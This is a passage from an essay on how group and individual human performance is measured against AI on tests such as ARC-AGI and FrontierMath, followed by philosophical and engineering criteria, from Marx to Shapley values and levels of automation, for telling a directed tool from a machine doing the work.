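Shaw thought that groups did better because their members corrected each other. She had some direct evidence from two later problems that nobody solved. According to AI Impacts, most of the suggestions that groups rejected on those problems were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. This is an advantage over working alone, since people are often bad at spotting their own mistakes.

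But the table doesn't show that the groups needed this advantage. On two of the puzzles they did only slightly better than the formula predicts, and with five groups the difference could easily be luck. Lorge and Solomon rejected the formula for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle because no individual solved it and three groups did. Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because if each person had a 13% chance, all 21 would still fail about once in 20 experiments, and a group of four would succeed 43% of the time.

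Lorge and Solomon suggested that groups could also beat the formula when a puzzle has two stages, because one member may solve the first and another the second. In the puzzle about the couples, the first stage is to realise that the boat should take only one couple at a time, although it has room for three people. Thirteen of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, but none of the groups did.

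Suppose 15% of people can do both stages of a puzzle, 15% can do only the first, 15% can do only the second and 55% can do neither. The chance that a group of four includes someone who can solve the whole puzzle is 48%. If the members combine their abilities, the group's chance of solving it rises to 61%, almost exactly what Shaw's groups achieved. Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to fit her results, so the match shows only that people could have pooled their abilities in this way.

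In the same model, a group can succeed even when *p* is zero. If half of all people can do only the first stage and the other half can do only the second, nobody can solve the puzzle alone, but 87.5% of random groups of four can. Every part of the problem must be within some member's reach, and the group must be able to put the parts together.

A larger experiment supports the idea that people sometimes combine their abilities. According to Scientific American, researchers at the University of Illinois gave 760 students letter and word problems. Groups of three, four or five did better than the best of the same number of people working alone. Pairs did no better than the better of two people working alone, and groups of five did no better than groups of three. In a 1952 study that AI Impacts lists, groups of four were also no better than pairs at a game like "twenty questions".

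Small puzzles may not have enough parts to keep five people busy. A large research project has many more, so its limit could be much higher. Groups also don't have an advantage at every task. AI Impacts mentions a 1938 study in which they were better than individuals at solving crosswords, but not at making them.

### Fifty thousand people against Kasparov

The 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and players on the internet was a much larger attempt to pool people's thinking. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

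A vote among 50,000 mostly average players should produce fairly average chess, because most of them will miss the best move in a difficult position. The team avoided this by following Irina Krush, who analysed the positions with other strong players. Voters could do this without recognising the best move themselves, as long as they recognised who was good at finding it.

Many players also analysed positions with chess programs at home. In 1999 these programs were very good at short tactical sequences but much less reliable in long endgames. "The World" was therefore a group with tools, and nobody can say how much the programs contributed.

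A small number of people did much of the analysis, though a large crowd was useful for finding them and for suggesting ideas they might have missed. To measure what the other voters added, we would need to compare this team, over many games, with a team of only Krush, the same few helpers and the same programs.

### Whether groups have a general intelligence

Some groups may be better at thinking together than others, whatever the problem. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists describe this with a single factor called general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups.

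In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next largest for 18%. The groups then played checkers against a computer. Their results correlated with their scores on the main factor at 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was only 0.18 with the members' average intelligence and 0.13 with the most intelligent member's, and neither of these was large enough to rule out chance.

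A second study, of 152 groups, gave similar results. It used an architectural design task instead of checkers, and 63 people also did this task alone. Their intelligence predicted how well they did, with a correlation of 0.33, but the average intelligence of a group's members didn't clearly predict how well the group did. Groups scored higher on the main factor when their members took turns speaking more equally and were better at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes. The eye test may not be a very good measure, though. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* points out that many people score near the top, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

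If Woolley and colleagues are right, choosing the cleverest people is a surprisingly poor way to build a clever group. However, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) collected 19 samples and found that all the attempts by Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the collective intelligence factor, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. Across the studies that compared the factor with a separate task, the combined correlation was 0.26, half what Woolley and colleagues had found for checkers. Most of the studies were also too small to detect such relationships reliably.

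Rowe and colleagues found almost no relationship between members' average IQ and group performance either, but they had only five samples. In earlier reviews, which covered group performance more widely, the correlation was 0.28. So it would be wrong to conclude that individual intelligence doesn't matter to groups.

Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The best predictor of this factor was how the members worked together, followed by their individual skill and then the composition of the group. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that all 22 studies were the team's own, that only about half had been published, and that the analysis left out independent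 studies whose results mostly conflicted with its finding. In their own experiment, two factors fitted the results better than one, though they had only 29 groups.

Two members of the 2021 team have since proposed a more complicated structure. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed data from the same numbers of studies, people and groups as the 2021 team, and favoured a hierarchical model with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning. There is fairly good evidence that some groups work together better than others, but it's less clear that one number can capture this for every kind of task.

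Even a well-established factor wouldn't show how far adding people can multiply thinking, because it ranks groups against each other, much as an IQ test ranks people. The same factor could appear even if every group did worse than its best member would have done alone.

### Two human scores on the same test

Researchers who compare AI with people have to decide whether to count an average person's answers or the best answers from a group. The choice can make a large difference, as it does on the ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

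ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, published two human scores when it launched ARC-AGI-2. The average test-taker scored 60%, but a human panel scored 100%, because each task had been solved by at least two people within two attempts.

These scores are easy to reconcile. If nine people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a task, the chance that none of them solves it is 0.4⁹ and the chance that exactly one does is 9 × 0.6 × 0.4⁸, which add up to about 0.4%. In a set of 120 tasks, every task would probably be solved by at least two people, although the average person would fail 48 of them.

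But the panel's 100% also follows from how the foundation chose the tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the foundation tried out 1,417 tasks on about 400 people and excluded those that fewer than two people solved, so every remaining task was bound to have at least two solvers. The score shows that people can do the tasks, which was the point of the rule, but no person or team achieved it on a test somebody else had set.

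A critical forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, counts over 300 excluded tasks. If people had an independent 60% chance on every task, only about five tasks would lack two solvers after nine tries at each, and only about 27 after seven. So people tended to fail on the same tasks, like the group whose members had all missed the same trick.

Some very hard tasks probably passed the screening by luck, as the post also points out. If only one person in nine can solve a task, two or more people in a random group of nine will solve it about 26% of the time. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that a task could also pass if two people solved just one of its test grids, though about two-thirds of the tasks had only one. They add that two independent testers later completed every task in the sets used for evaluation.

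The 60% average is uncertain. Chollet and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62% of their attempts at all the test grids, including those the foundation later excluded. On the rest, the figure was 66%, or 75% if each task is weighted equally. According to the forum post, it was 53% or less on the tasks ARC Prize uses to rank AI systems. The test-takers might also have done better with more time or different pay. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, so it made sense to give up quickly on a difficult one and try the next.

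When ARC Prize launched the test, no AI system on its list scored more than 4%. By the time of the post, Google's Gemini Deep Think had scored 85%, which was much better than the average person but worse than the panel. Whether AI had beaten humans therefore depended on which of the two it was compared with.

An earlier study, *H-ARC* (2024), measured how well people did on the first version of the test. For 98.8% of the tasks, at least one of about ten people recruited online found the solution. The study concludes that among ten random people on the internet, at least one will be able to solve any given task. But the ten might give several different answers, and without the researchers' answer key you would have to work out which was right.

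This matters less for ARC tasks than for many other tasks, because a group can test a proposed rule on the example grids. A real team, perhaps even a small one, might therefore get close to the panel's score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) mentions that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version, and that between them they solved every one. They were presumably better at such puzzles than most people, so we can infer little from their scores about how a random pair would do.

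ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve all of them, because at least two people beat each game. ARC Prize again excluded or revised games that were too difficult. In the 25 games whose results it has published, people won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

The score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions the player uses compared with a human. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human on each level for comparison, but switched to the median human because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. It also loosened a limit on the score for each level. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so the choice of human doesn't always matter much.

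### Forty mathematicians in eight teams

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. To see how well people could do on it, Epoch AI held a competition in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025. About forty people took part, both exceptional undergraduates and people with advanced training in mathematics. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. They could use the internet and write computer programs, but couldn't use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team.

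Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the 23 problems. The teams combined solved eight (35%), counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the two best models on the test at the time, solved 22%, more than the average team but less than all the teams together. It solved no problem that all of the teams had failed.

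If each team had had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, the eight teams between them would have solved about 81% of them. They solved less than half that many, because all eight failed on the same 15 problems. This may be partly because the competition covered four advanced areas of mathematics, and no team had an expert in all of them. The teams were also short of time. A team that worked through all the problems together would have had less than 12 minutes for each, while people who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

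Epoch AI got the 35% by counting a problem as solved if any team got it right, so the figure doesn't show what one team of forty would have scored. A single team might have scored higher, because each expert could have concentrated on a few suitable problems and people could have combined their different knowledge. But it would also have had to choose between conflicting answers, which could have lowered the score. The results don't show which effect would have been stronger.

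Epoch AI thought the combined score was too generous to people, because they had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one. It also thought the average was too harsh, because of the missing experts, and it put human performance in the competition at about 20–30%. It then estimated scores for the whole of FrontierMath by adjusting for problem difficulty, which gave 30% for the average team and 52% for the combined teams. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37%, when its actual score on the whole set was 19%, so the human figures may also be far too high.

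Models have since far exceeded all of these scores. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, which was not part of the 2025 competition. It then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer measure improvement. The choice of human score determined whether AI had beaten people at FrontierMath in 2025, but it makes little difference for a model that can solve nearly every problem.

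### Which people to compare with a machine

On both tests, the human score depends heavily on the way of counting.

| | ARC-AGI-2 | FrontierMath competition |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 60% (individuals) | 19% (teams of four or five) |
| Combined human score | 100% (at least two people solved it) | 35% (at least one team solved it) |
| AI score | 4% at most at the launch, later 85% (Gemini Deep Think) | 22% (o4-mini) |

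Which row to use depends on the question. An employer who wants to know whether a machine can do one person's job should compare it with one person with the usual training and equipment. Someone who wants to know whether a machine could out-think a company or a government needs to compare it with an organised team, which has to agree on an answer. The combined score can show that a problem is within human reach, but it measures what a group could do if it always knew which member was right.

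If we score humanity on FrontierMath by taking the best answer anyone alive can give to each problem, no machine can score higher. The people who wrote the problems had to know the answers, so humanity's score is 100% by definition. The same is true of any test with an answer key that people wrote. Against humanity as a whole, a machine could show that it was ahead only by solving problems that nobody has solved, or by being faster or cheaper.

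Cost is easy to get wrong when several people contribute to one score. ARC Prize gave the same cost, $17 per task, for the average test-taker, who gets 60%, and the panel, which gets 100%. But if nine people try a task and 60% of them succeed, the success bonuses alone come to $27, before the fee for turning up, so $17 can't cover a whole panel. A machine that costs $17 per task is about as expensive as one average test-taker and much cheaper than the panel.

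The number of attempts should match too. If people get credit when any of eight teams succeeds, the machine should get eight attempts. Its extra attempts may help less than extra human teams would, because copies of one model probably share more blind spots than people with different educations do.

Equipment can matter as much as the number of people. The mathematicians at Epoch AI's competition would have done worse without the internet, and every team could have scored at least 22% by copying o4-mini's answers. Machines also need equipment to take a test. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps track of during a game.

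## Criteria for telling a directed tool from a machine at work

An AI model's test score can depend on the software around it, just as a mathematician's can depend on whether she has a computer. To say whose ability a score measures, we first have to decide which things are equipment and who is using them. Writers on economics, animal behaviour and the philosophy of mind have approached this in different ways, asking who supplies the power and skill, who guides the work, who chooses the steps, whether the object is part of its user, and how much would be lost without the person or the machine.

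### Power and skill

The simplest test is the source of power. A tool runs on its user's strength, and a machine runs on something else, such as an ox, a river or an engine. Karl Marx rejected this test in *Capital Volume One* (1867) because it leads to absurd results. An ox-drawn plough, which farmers used in very different periods, would be a machine. Claussen's circular loom, which wove 96,000 rows of thread a minute, would be a mere tool because a single labourer worked it. The same loom would become a machine if a steam engine drove it.

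Marx looked instead at what handles the working part. On a spinning wheel, the spinner's foot supplies the power while her hand draws out and twists the thread, which is the actual spinning. He defined a machine as a mechanism that, once in motion, does with its own tools what a worker used to do with similar ones. By this definition, it is a machine whether a person or an engine drives it. John Wyatt described his 1735 spinning machine as one "to spin without fingers" and didn't mention that a donkey would turn it.

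The best evidence for Marx's view is that machines removed a limit that extra strength could not remove. People can only use as many tools at once as their hands and feet allow. Marx says that spinners who could manage two threads at once were almost as rare as people with two heads. A much stronger spinner would still have made one thread at a time, while the spinning jenny had 12 to 18 spindles from the beginning.

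By this definition, a treadwheel crane is already a machine. The people walking in the wheel only supply power, while the rope and drum hold the stone. Marx says much the same about a person who turns the crank of a mill. Once people only supply power, it is an accident that the power comes from muscles, and wind, water or steam can replace them.

Mumford's *Technics and Civilization* (1934) distinguishes machines from tools by how far a device works independently of both its operator's strength and skill. (Mumford also used "the machine" much more broadly, to mean the whole of technology, including knowledge, skills and simple tools, in a passage that The Frailest Thing's *choice and the machine* (2014) reproduces.) Cook's *The difference between machines and tools* illustrates the role of skill with an example from the writer Scott Russell Sanders. Sanders ruined many pieces of wood before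 he could saw a right angle by hand, but a powered mitre box lets anybody do it. He concludes that a tool relies on the skill of the person using it, whereas a machine has the skill built in.

A ruler is a problem for Sanders because it lets a child draw a straighter line than most adults can draw freehand. Much of the skill is in the ruler, but nobody calls it a machine. A helicopter is a problem for the opposite reason, because it supplies all its own power but still takes great skill to fly. Marx's definition doesn't fit machines that never took over a worker's job, such as an X-ray machine, since nobody used to make X-rays by hand.

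### Guidance

St. Amant and Horton (2007), in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, describe Benjamin Beck's 1980 definition of animal tool use as the standard one in their field. Beck requires the animal to use an unattached object to change something more efficiently, to hold or carry the object during use or just before, and to be responsible for its "proper and effective orientation". By this definition, a rat that presses a lever in its cage to get food isn't using a tool, because the lever is attached to the cage.

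St. Amant and Horton think that control matters more than whether the object is attached. They imagine a string that hangs inside a tube, anchored at the top, with a hook on the end. A bird swings the hook until it catches the handle of a bucket of food, then pulls the bucket up. Beck's definition excludes this because the string is attached, but St. Amant and Horton count it as tool use because the bird can move the hook freely. A crane is also a hook on an anchored line, so their definition seems to include it and Beck's doesn't.

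Shumaker, Walkup and Beck revised the definition of tool use in 2011 to allow attached objects, provided that the user holds the tool and manipulates it directly. Dani and Ramsey (2025) point out in *Tool Use Beyond Humans* that this makes hunting with a spear or a bow tool use, but hunting with a rifle "construction", like building a nest, because the shooter doesn't handle the bullet or control every connection between the rifle, the bullet and the animal. They think rifle hunting is much closer to spear hunting, which seems right. A crane driver is in the same position as the shooter, since she holds a joystick and never touches the hook.

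The philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked what makes a movement something a person does and not just something that happens to their body. His 1978 answer, which Di Nucci quotes at length in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, is that the person guides the movement while it happens. To guide it, they only need to be ready and able to correct it. Frankfurt's example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. If he is happy with its speed and direction, he may never touch the controls, but the car is still under his guidance because he would step in if something went wrong.

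Frankfurt also noticed that some movements correct themselves without the person's guidance. In an example that Carter repeats, a person's pupils widen when the light fades, but widening them isn't something the person does. An automated crane that adjusts for gusts of wind is similar, because something other than the person in the control room keeps the container on course.

Di Nucci discusses a case that shows why guidance is needed. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample her to death. He wanted her dead and his shot caused her death, but it would be strange to say that he killed her intentionally, because he had no control over the pigs. For the same reason, someone who asks a machine for a result and gets it hasn't necessarily guided the work.

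However, a tool doesn't have to be guided the whole time it is working. A hunter can't correct a spear after throwing it, but the spear is still a tool. Dani and Ramsey accept that vultures use tools when they drop stones on eggs. Being able to stop a machine isn't enough to count as guiding it, either. A train passenger sitting beside the emergency brake is ready and able to stop the train, but isn't driving it. To guide a machine, a person also seems to need some way to steer it towards the result.

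### Choice of steps

A passenger who tells a taxi driver "left here, then second right" has chosen the route, and the driver carries it out. A passenger who says "the station, please" has chosen only the destination and delegated the choice of route to the driver, though both passengers get what they asked for.

The idea of a machine that needs only a goal is at least as old as Aristotle. In Book I of the *Politics*, he imagines shuttles that weave by themselves and says that master craftsmen would then need no servants. Such a shuttle would work out where to go from an order, while an ordinary one needs a weaver to direct it.

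The main advantage of looking at who or what chooses the steps is that it explains how the same device can be a tool in one use and something more in another. An engineer can tell an AI coding agent to change one word on a given line, and the agent does little more than a text editor would. If she tells it to find out why customers can't log in and fix the problem, it has to choose where to look, what to change and how to check the result.

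We can roughly measure how much a person leaves to the machine by counting the options that remain. If a job involves ten yes-or-no decisions, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to do it. A person who settles eight of the decisions in advance leaves the machine four ways to choose from, and a person who settles two leaves 256. This count treats all decisions as equally important, but one decision about how to store customers' passwords may matter more than fifty about what to name the files.

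Choosing the steps is different from doing the work, though. A concert pianist plays the notes the composer chose, in the composer's order, and we still say that the pianist played the piece. A traveller who tosses a coin at every junction lets the coin determine the route, but the traveller still does the travelling. The result of each toss doesn't depend on where the traveller wants to go, whereas a taxi driver's choice of route does. So a machine takes over the choice of means only if its choices depend on the goal.

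Marx mentions an attachment that stops a power loom when the thread runs out. The attachment responds to the weaver's goal, but only in a very limited way, because an engineer decided in advance exactly what the loom should do and when. An AI agent's response to an unfamiliar error is harder to trace to anyone's decision. Whether something is a directed tool or a machine at work also depends on how closely we look. A crane driver chooses the path of the load, but the crane's electronics may set the speed of each motor at each moment.

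### Being part of the agent

If a tool is part of the person who uses it, there's no need to divide the credit between them. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) propose that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking when it happened inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers use the computer game Tetris as an example, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Players take about one second to turn a shape by 90 degrees in their imagination, but about 0.3 seconds to choose and press a button that turns it on the screen. They often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to place it. Clark and Chalmers ask us to imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns the shapes as fast as the button does. If we'd call what the implant does thinking, they see no good reason to treat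 the button differently.

In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does the same job for him as Inga's memory does for her.

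Dani and Ramsey describe the idea that someone who grasps a screwdriver forms a single system with it, can make new movements, and feels the screw through the tip. St. Amant and Horton mention a study of macaques that found evidence that the brain includes a tool in its map of the body while the animal is using it. A person pushing on a lever can also feel through the bar whether the stone is starting to move.

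The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that using something, however closely, doesn't make it part of your mind. A plant depends on sunlight to grow, but the sun isn't part of the plant. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks close interaction is enough. Clark and Chalmers have a partial answer, because they also require the object to do the right kind of job. It is less certain that a notebook does the same job as memory. If Inga learns that the museum has moved, she will probably stop believing the old address, while Otto's old entry stays in his notebook until he crosses it out. People who reject the extended mind can still accept that we rely heavily on tools. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a rival view, embedded cognition, on which our surroundings help us to think but aren't literally parts of our minds.

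Clark applied his view to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), writing that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". In an interview that Downes (2025) quotes, Clark says that information stored elsewhere is part of your mind if it is properly integrated with what your brain knows, and he expects more personalised AI to make this routine. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) suggest that work with generative AI is "midtended", meaning that it falls between creation that a person directs from within and an extension of the person's thinking.

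An AI system that has helped someone with their notes and plans for years could resemble Otto's notebook fairly closely. An agent that writes 2,000 lines of code overnight for an engineer doesn't, because Otto wrote the entries himself and uses them all the time, while the engineer may never read the code. If the code were part of her mind, she would have beliefs about the program that would surprise her.

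Clark and Chalmers require reliable coupling, meaning that the resource is generally there when the person needs it. This makes their idea a poor test for tools in general. A hammer I borrow for one nail isn't reliably available to me, but it is as much a tool as one I own. A pacemaker is always with its owner and does part of the heart's job, but the owner doesn't direct it.

If close interaction can make a crane part of its driver, we need some further reason to deny that it also makes the driver part of the crane. Clark has written that in extended thinking the human organism "remains the core and currently the most active element". *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this and considers systems in which people extend a machine's thinking. Warehouse software that tells workers where to go might be an example.

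### Contribution

Clark and Chalmers remark that removing Otto's notebook would make him less capable, just as removing part of his brain would. We can use removal as a separate test and ask how much of the result would be lost without the person and how much without the machine.

If we measure each contributor's share by how much would be lost without it, the shares often add up to more than the whole result. A crane and its driver can lift nothing without each other, so each seems to deserve all the credit.

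The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way around this in 1953. His method brings in the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average of what its arrival adds. A driver and a crane that are each useless alone can arrive in two orders.

| Order of arrival | Driver adds | Crane adds |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, then crane | 0 | 1 lift |
| Crane, then driver | 1 lift | 0 |
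| Average | ½ | ½ |

The driver and the crane each get half the credit. But if the crane can work alone and the driver just sits in the cab, the crane adds one lift whether it arrives first or second, and the driver adds nothing either way, so the crane gets all the credit.

The method also handles cases where both sides can do something alone. Suppose an engineer working alone can finish 4 features of a program in a month, an AI agent with only a list of requests can finish 2, and together they finish 10. If the engineer arrives first, she adds 4 and the agent adds 6. If the agent arrives first, it adds 2 and she adds 8. On average the engineer gets credit for 6 features and the agent for 4.

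Shapley proved that this is the only method that meets four reasonable conditions. The shares add up to the whole result, contributors who make the same difference get the same share, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing, and a contributor's share for two separate jobs combined is the sum of its shares for each. This is a strong reason to use the method if we need to divide a result into shares.

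But the shares depend on how we list the contributors, even when the lift itself stays the same. If we count the engine and the cable separately, the lift needs the driver, the engine and the cable, each useless without the other two, and the driver's share falls from a half to a third. If we listed a hundred necessary parts, her share would be about 1%.

The shares of credit also depend on who else is available. With one crane and nine qualified drivers, the crane gets nine-tenths of the credit, because it adds something unless it arrives first. The drivers share the remaining tenth. With one driver and nine cranes, the driver gets nine-tenths. This is a sensible way to measure how hard someone is to replace, but a poor way to find out who did the lifting, since a driver does the same work however many others are available.

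Something similar could happen to the engineer. If the agent improves until it can finish 8 features alone, while the pair still finish 10, her share falls from 6 features to 3, even though she is as good at her job as before.

### Five cases

The first three cases are a lever for moving a heavy stone, a treadwheel crane with people in the wheel and someone outside directing them, and an engine crane with a driver. The fourth is an automated port crane that gets a list of containers from a computer, plans and corrects its own movements, and alerts the control room if something goes wrong. The last is an AI coding agent whose engineer gives it a goal and reviews the result. In the table, "tool" means that a person directs the device, and "machine" means that the device does the work. For contribution, the people count as one party and the device as another. The AI agent's figures come from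 the example in which it finishes 2 features alone.

| | Power and skill | Guidance | Choice of steps | Part of the agent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | Tool | Tool | Tool | Plausible while the person holds it | Half each |
| Treadwheel crane | Mixed: people supply the power, but the crane holds the load | Tool, for the person giving directions | Tool | No | Half each |
| Engine crane with driver | Mixed: the engine supplies the power and the driver much of the skill | Tool | Mostly tool | Possible for an experienced driver | Half each |
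| Automated port crane | Machine | Machine, unless the control room can steer it in time | Machine | No | All to the crane, over an hour |
| AI coding agent | Mostly machine | Depends on how closely the engineer follows the work | Mostly machine | Doubtful | 60% engineer, 40% agent |

The lever and the port crane are fairly easy to classify, but the treadwheel crane and the engine crane between them are not. People who care most about power will say that the treadwheel crane is more of a tool than the engine crane, because human muscles do all the lifting. But the people walking in the wheel may not be able to see the stone, while the driver of an engine crane watches it all the way up and decides where it goes. Anyone who cares most about guidance could reasonably say that the driver is closer to doing the lifting than the walkers are.

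We can't use shares of contribution to distinguish the lever from either of these cranes, since in all three cases the person and the device are each useless alone. The shares also depend on how long we remove people for. The port crane could work without anyone for an hour, but over a year it would need people to repair it, so their share would rise.

The AI coding agent is hard to classify because whether it is a directed tool or a machine at work depends on how the engineer uses it, and that may change within a day. In the morning she might approve each change before the agent continues, and in the afternoon she might leave it alone until it has finished.

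### Whether there are only degrees

One response to the hard cases is that tools and machines differ only in degree, with no line between them. Several of the people who drew the distinctions admit this. Mumford treated a machine's independence as a matter of degree. Marx said he was concerned only with "striking and general characteristics", because historical periods have no sharp boundaries. Beck wrote that tool use "dovetails imperceptibly with other categories of behavior".

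St. Amant and Horton think that behaviour comes closer to tool use as it goes from accidental to incidental to controlled. Their example is a chimpanzee cracking a nut with a stone. If the stone slips from the chimpanzee's hand and hits the nut anyway, the chimpanzee had less control than usual, but it would be hard to argue that it wasn't using a tool.

This seems correct for guidance and for each of the other criteria. But a gradual difference can still be real, like the difference between day and night. There is also no single scale that runs from a hammer to an AI agent, because the treadwheel crane and the engine crane swap places when we switch from power to guidance.

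Animal research gives another reason to be careful with a single label. Dani and Ramsey mention a 2011 experiment that compared woodpecker finches that use tools with finches that don't. The researchers expected the tool users to learn new physical problems faster because the problems resembled what they did in the wild, but they did no better on these and did better only on one general learning task. The researchers could therefore infer little about how clever a finch was from its tool use. Similarly, we can infer little about how much a user understands or controls an AI system from hearing it called "just a tool".

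Dani and Ramsey divide tool use into four kinds, according to whether the animal keeps hold of the object and whether the object has a mechanical effect or changes the flow of information. A similar division would help with AI. A manager who wants to know how much training a new employee needs should ask whether the skill is in the person or the machine. Someone worried about accidents should ask who could correct the machine in time, and someone deciding whether to replace a worker should ask what the team would produce without that worker. All three could reach different conclusions about the same machine without contradicting each other.

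### People who take orders

A labourer also carries out a foreman's plans, so a good test for tools should explain why the labourer isn't one. Aristotle thought some people were tools. In the part of the *Politics* where he defends slavery, he calls the rudder a ship pilot's lifeless tool and the lookout a living one.

Labourers supply their own strength and skill, so in these respects they are more like a machine than a hammer. Marx thought that people in some jobs had become merely a source of power, which an animal or an engine could replace. He also thought that horses were the worst of the older sources of power, partly because "a horse has a head of his own".

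The definitions of animal tool use allow living things to be tools, but usually only when the user physically controls them. Some macaques hold up an infant to discourage an attacker, and both pairs of researchers count the infant as a tool. St. Amant and Horton point out that we don't generally call it tool use when a hunter puts out a salt lick to attract deer, because the hunter only gives the deer a reason to come. Wages similarly give a worker a reason to work, so a paid worker wouldn't be a tool. On Frankfurt's account, a foreman who watches every movement and corrects mistakes may be guiding the stone, but the labourers are still guiding their own arms and legs.

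If the criterion is who chooses the steps, whether a worker counts as a tool depends on the orders he receives. A labourer who pushes when the trumpet sounds and stops when the bell rings has chosen almost nothing, and would count as a tool. Fontana would not, because the Pope gave him a goal and he worked out how to achieve it. This result is uncomfortable because it would make the worker with the least freedom the most like a hammer, but it correctly describes how much each of them decided.

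An assistant who has remembered her employer's appointments for twenty years could meet Clark and Chalmers's condition of reliable access just as well as Otto's notebook does. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, some of her memories might be part of her employer's. But they are also part of her own mind, which is one reason to doubt that reliable access is enough to extend a mind.

Shapley's method treats people and equipment the same way. If a lift needs a driver, a crane and someone to give signals, and each is useless without the others, each gets a third of the credit. If a camera replaced the person giving signals and did the same job, it would get that person's whole share.

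A labourer differs from a hammer because they have purposes of their own and can resent the work, bargain over it or refuse to do it. None of the five criteria measures this, so a person can resemble a tool by several of them without being one, and a machine can meet all five without having any purpose.

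## How engineers, courts and AI developers decide who did the work

Engineers who design control systems and judges who hear claims have to settle hard cases that philosophers can leave open. They usually ask a narrower question than who did the work, such as who has to keep watch or who should pay for an accident, and an answer that suits one purpose may not suit another.

### Ten ways to share decisions with a computer

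In 1978 the MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank studied remotely controlled undersea robots. Signals travel slowly through water, so a robot that waited for instructions about every movement would get little done. Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways to divide decisions between a person and a computer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a proposal for rating the risks of AI agents, traces later scales of automation to this list.

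| Level | What the person and the computer do |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision, and the computer only carries it out |
| 2 | The computer lists the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one, which the person can ignore |
| 4 | The computer chooses an action, and the person decides whether to do it |
| 5 | The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves |
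| 6 | The computer chooses an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all |

Levels 5 and 6 look similar, but if the person falls asleep, the computer keeps waiting for approval at level 5 and goes ahead without it at level 6.

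Sheridan and Verplank's scale measures who makes the decisions, regardless of who supplies the strength. A crane driver who chooses every movement is at level 1 even if the engine does all the lifting, so she would be at the same level as someone controlling a toy crane.

A single number can also leave out a lot, because most jobs involve several kinds of decision. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each its own level of automation. A hospital scanner might collect and analyse images almost entirely by itself, while a doctor chooses the treatment.

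### Who is driving

The best-known scale of automation is for cars. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes it as standard J3016, with levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the car's system controls either the steering or the speed. At Level 2 it controls both, but a person has to watch the road and correct the system. At Level 3 the system also monitors the road, in conditions its maker designed it for, such as slow motorway traffic. The person can look away but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4 the system can bring the car to a safe stop if nobody takes over, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could.

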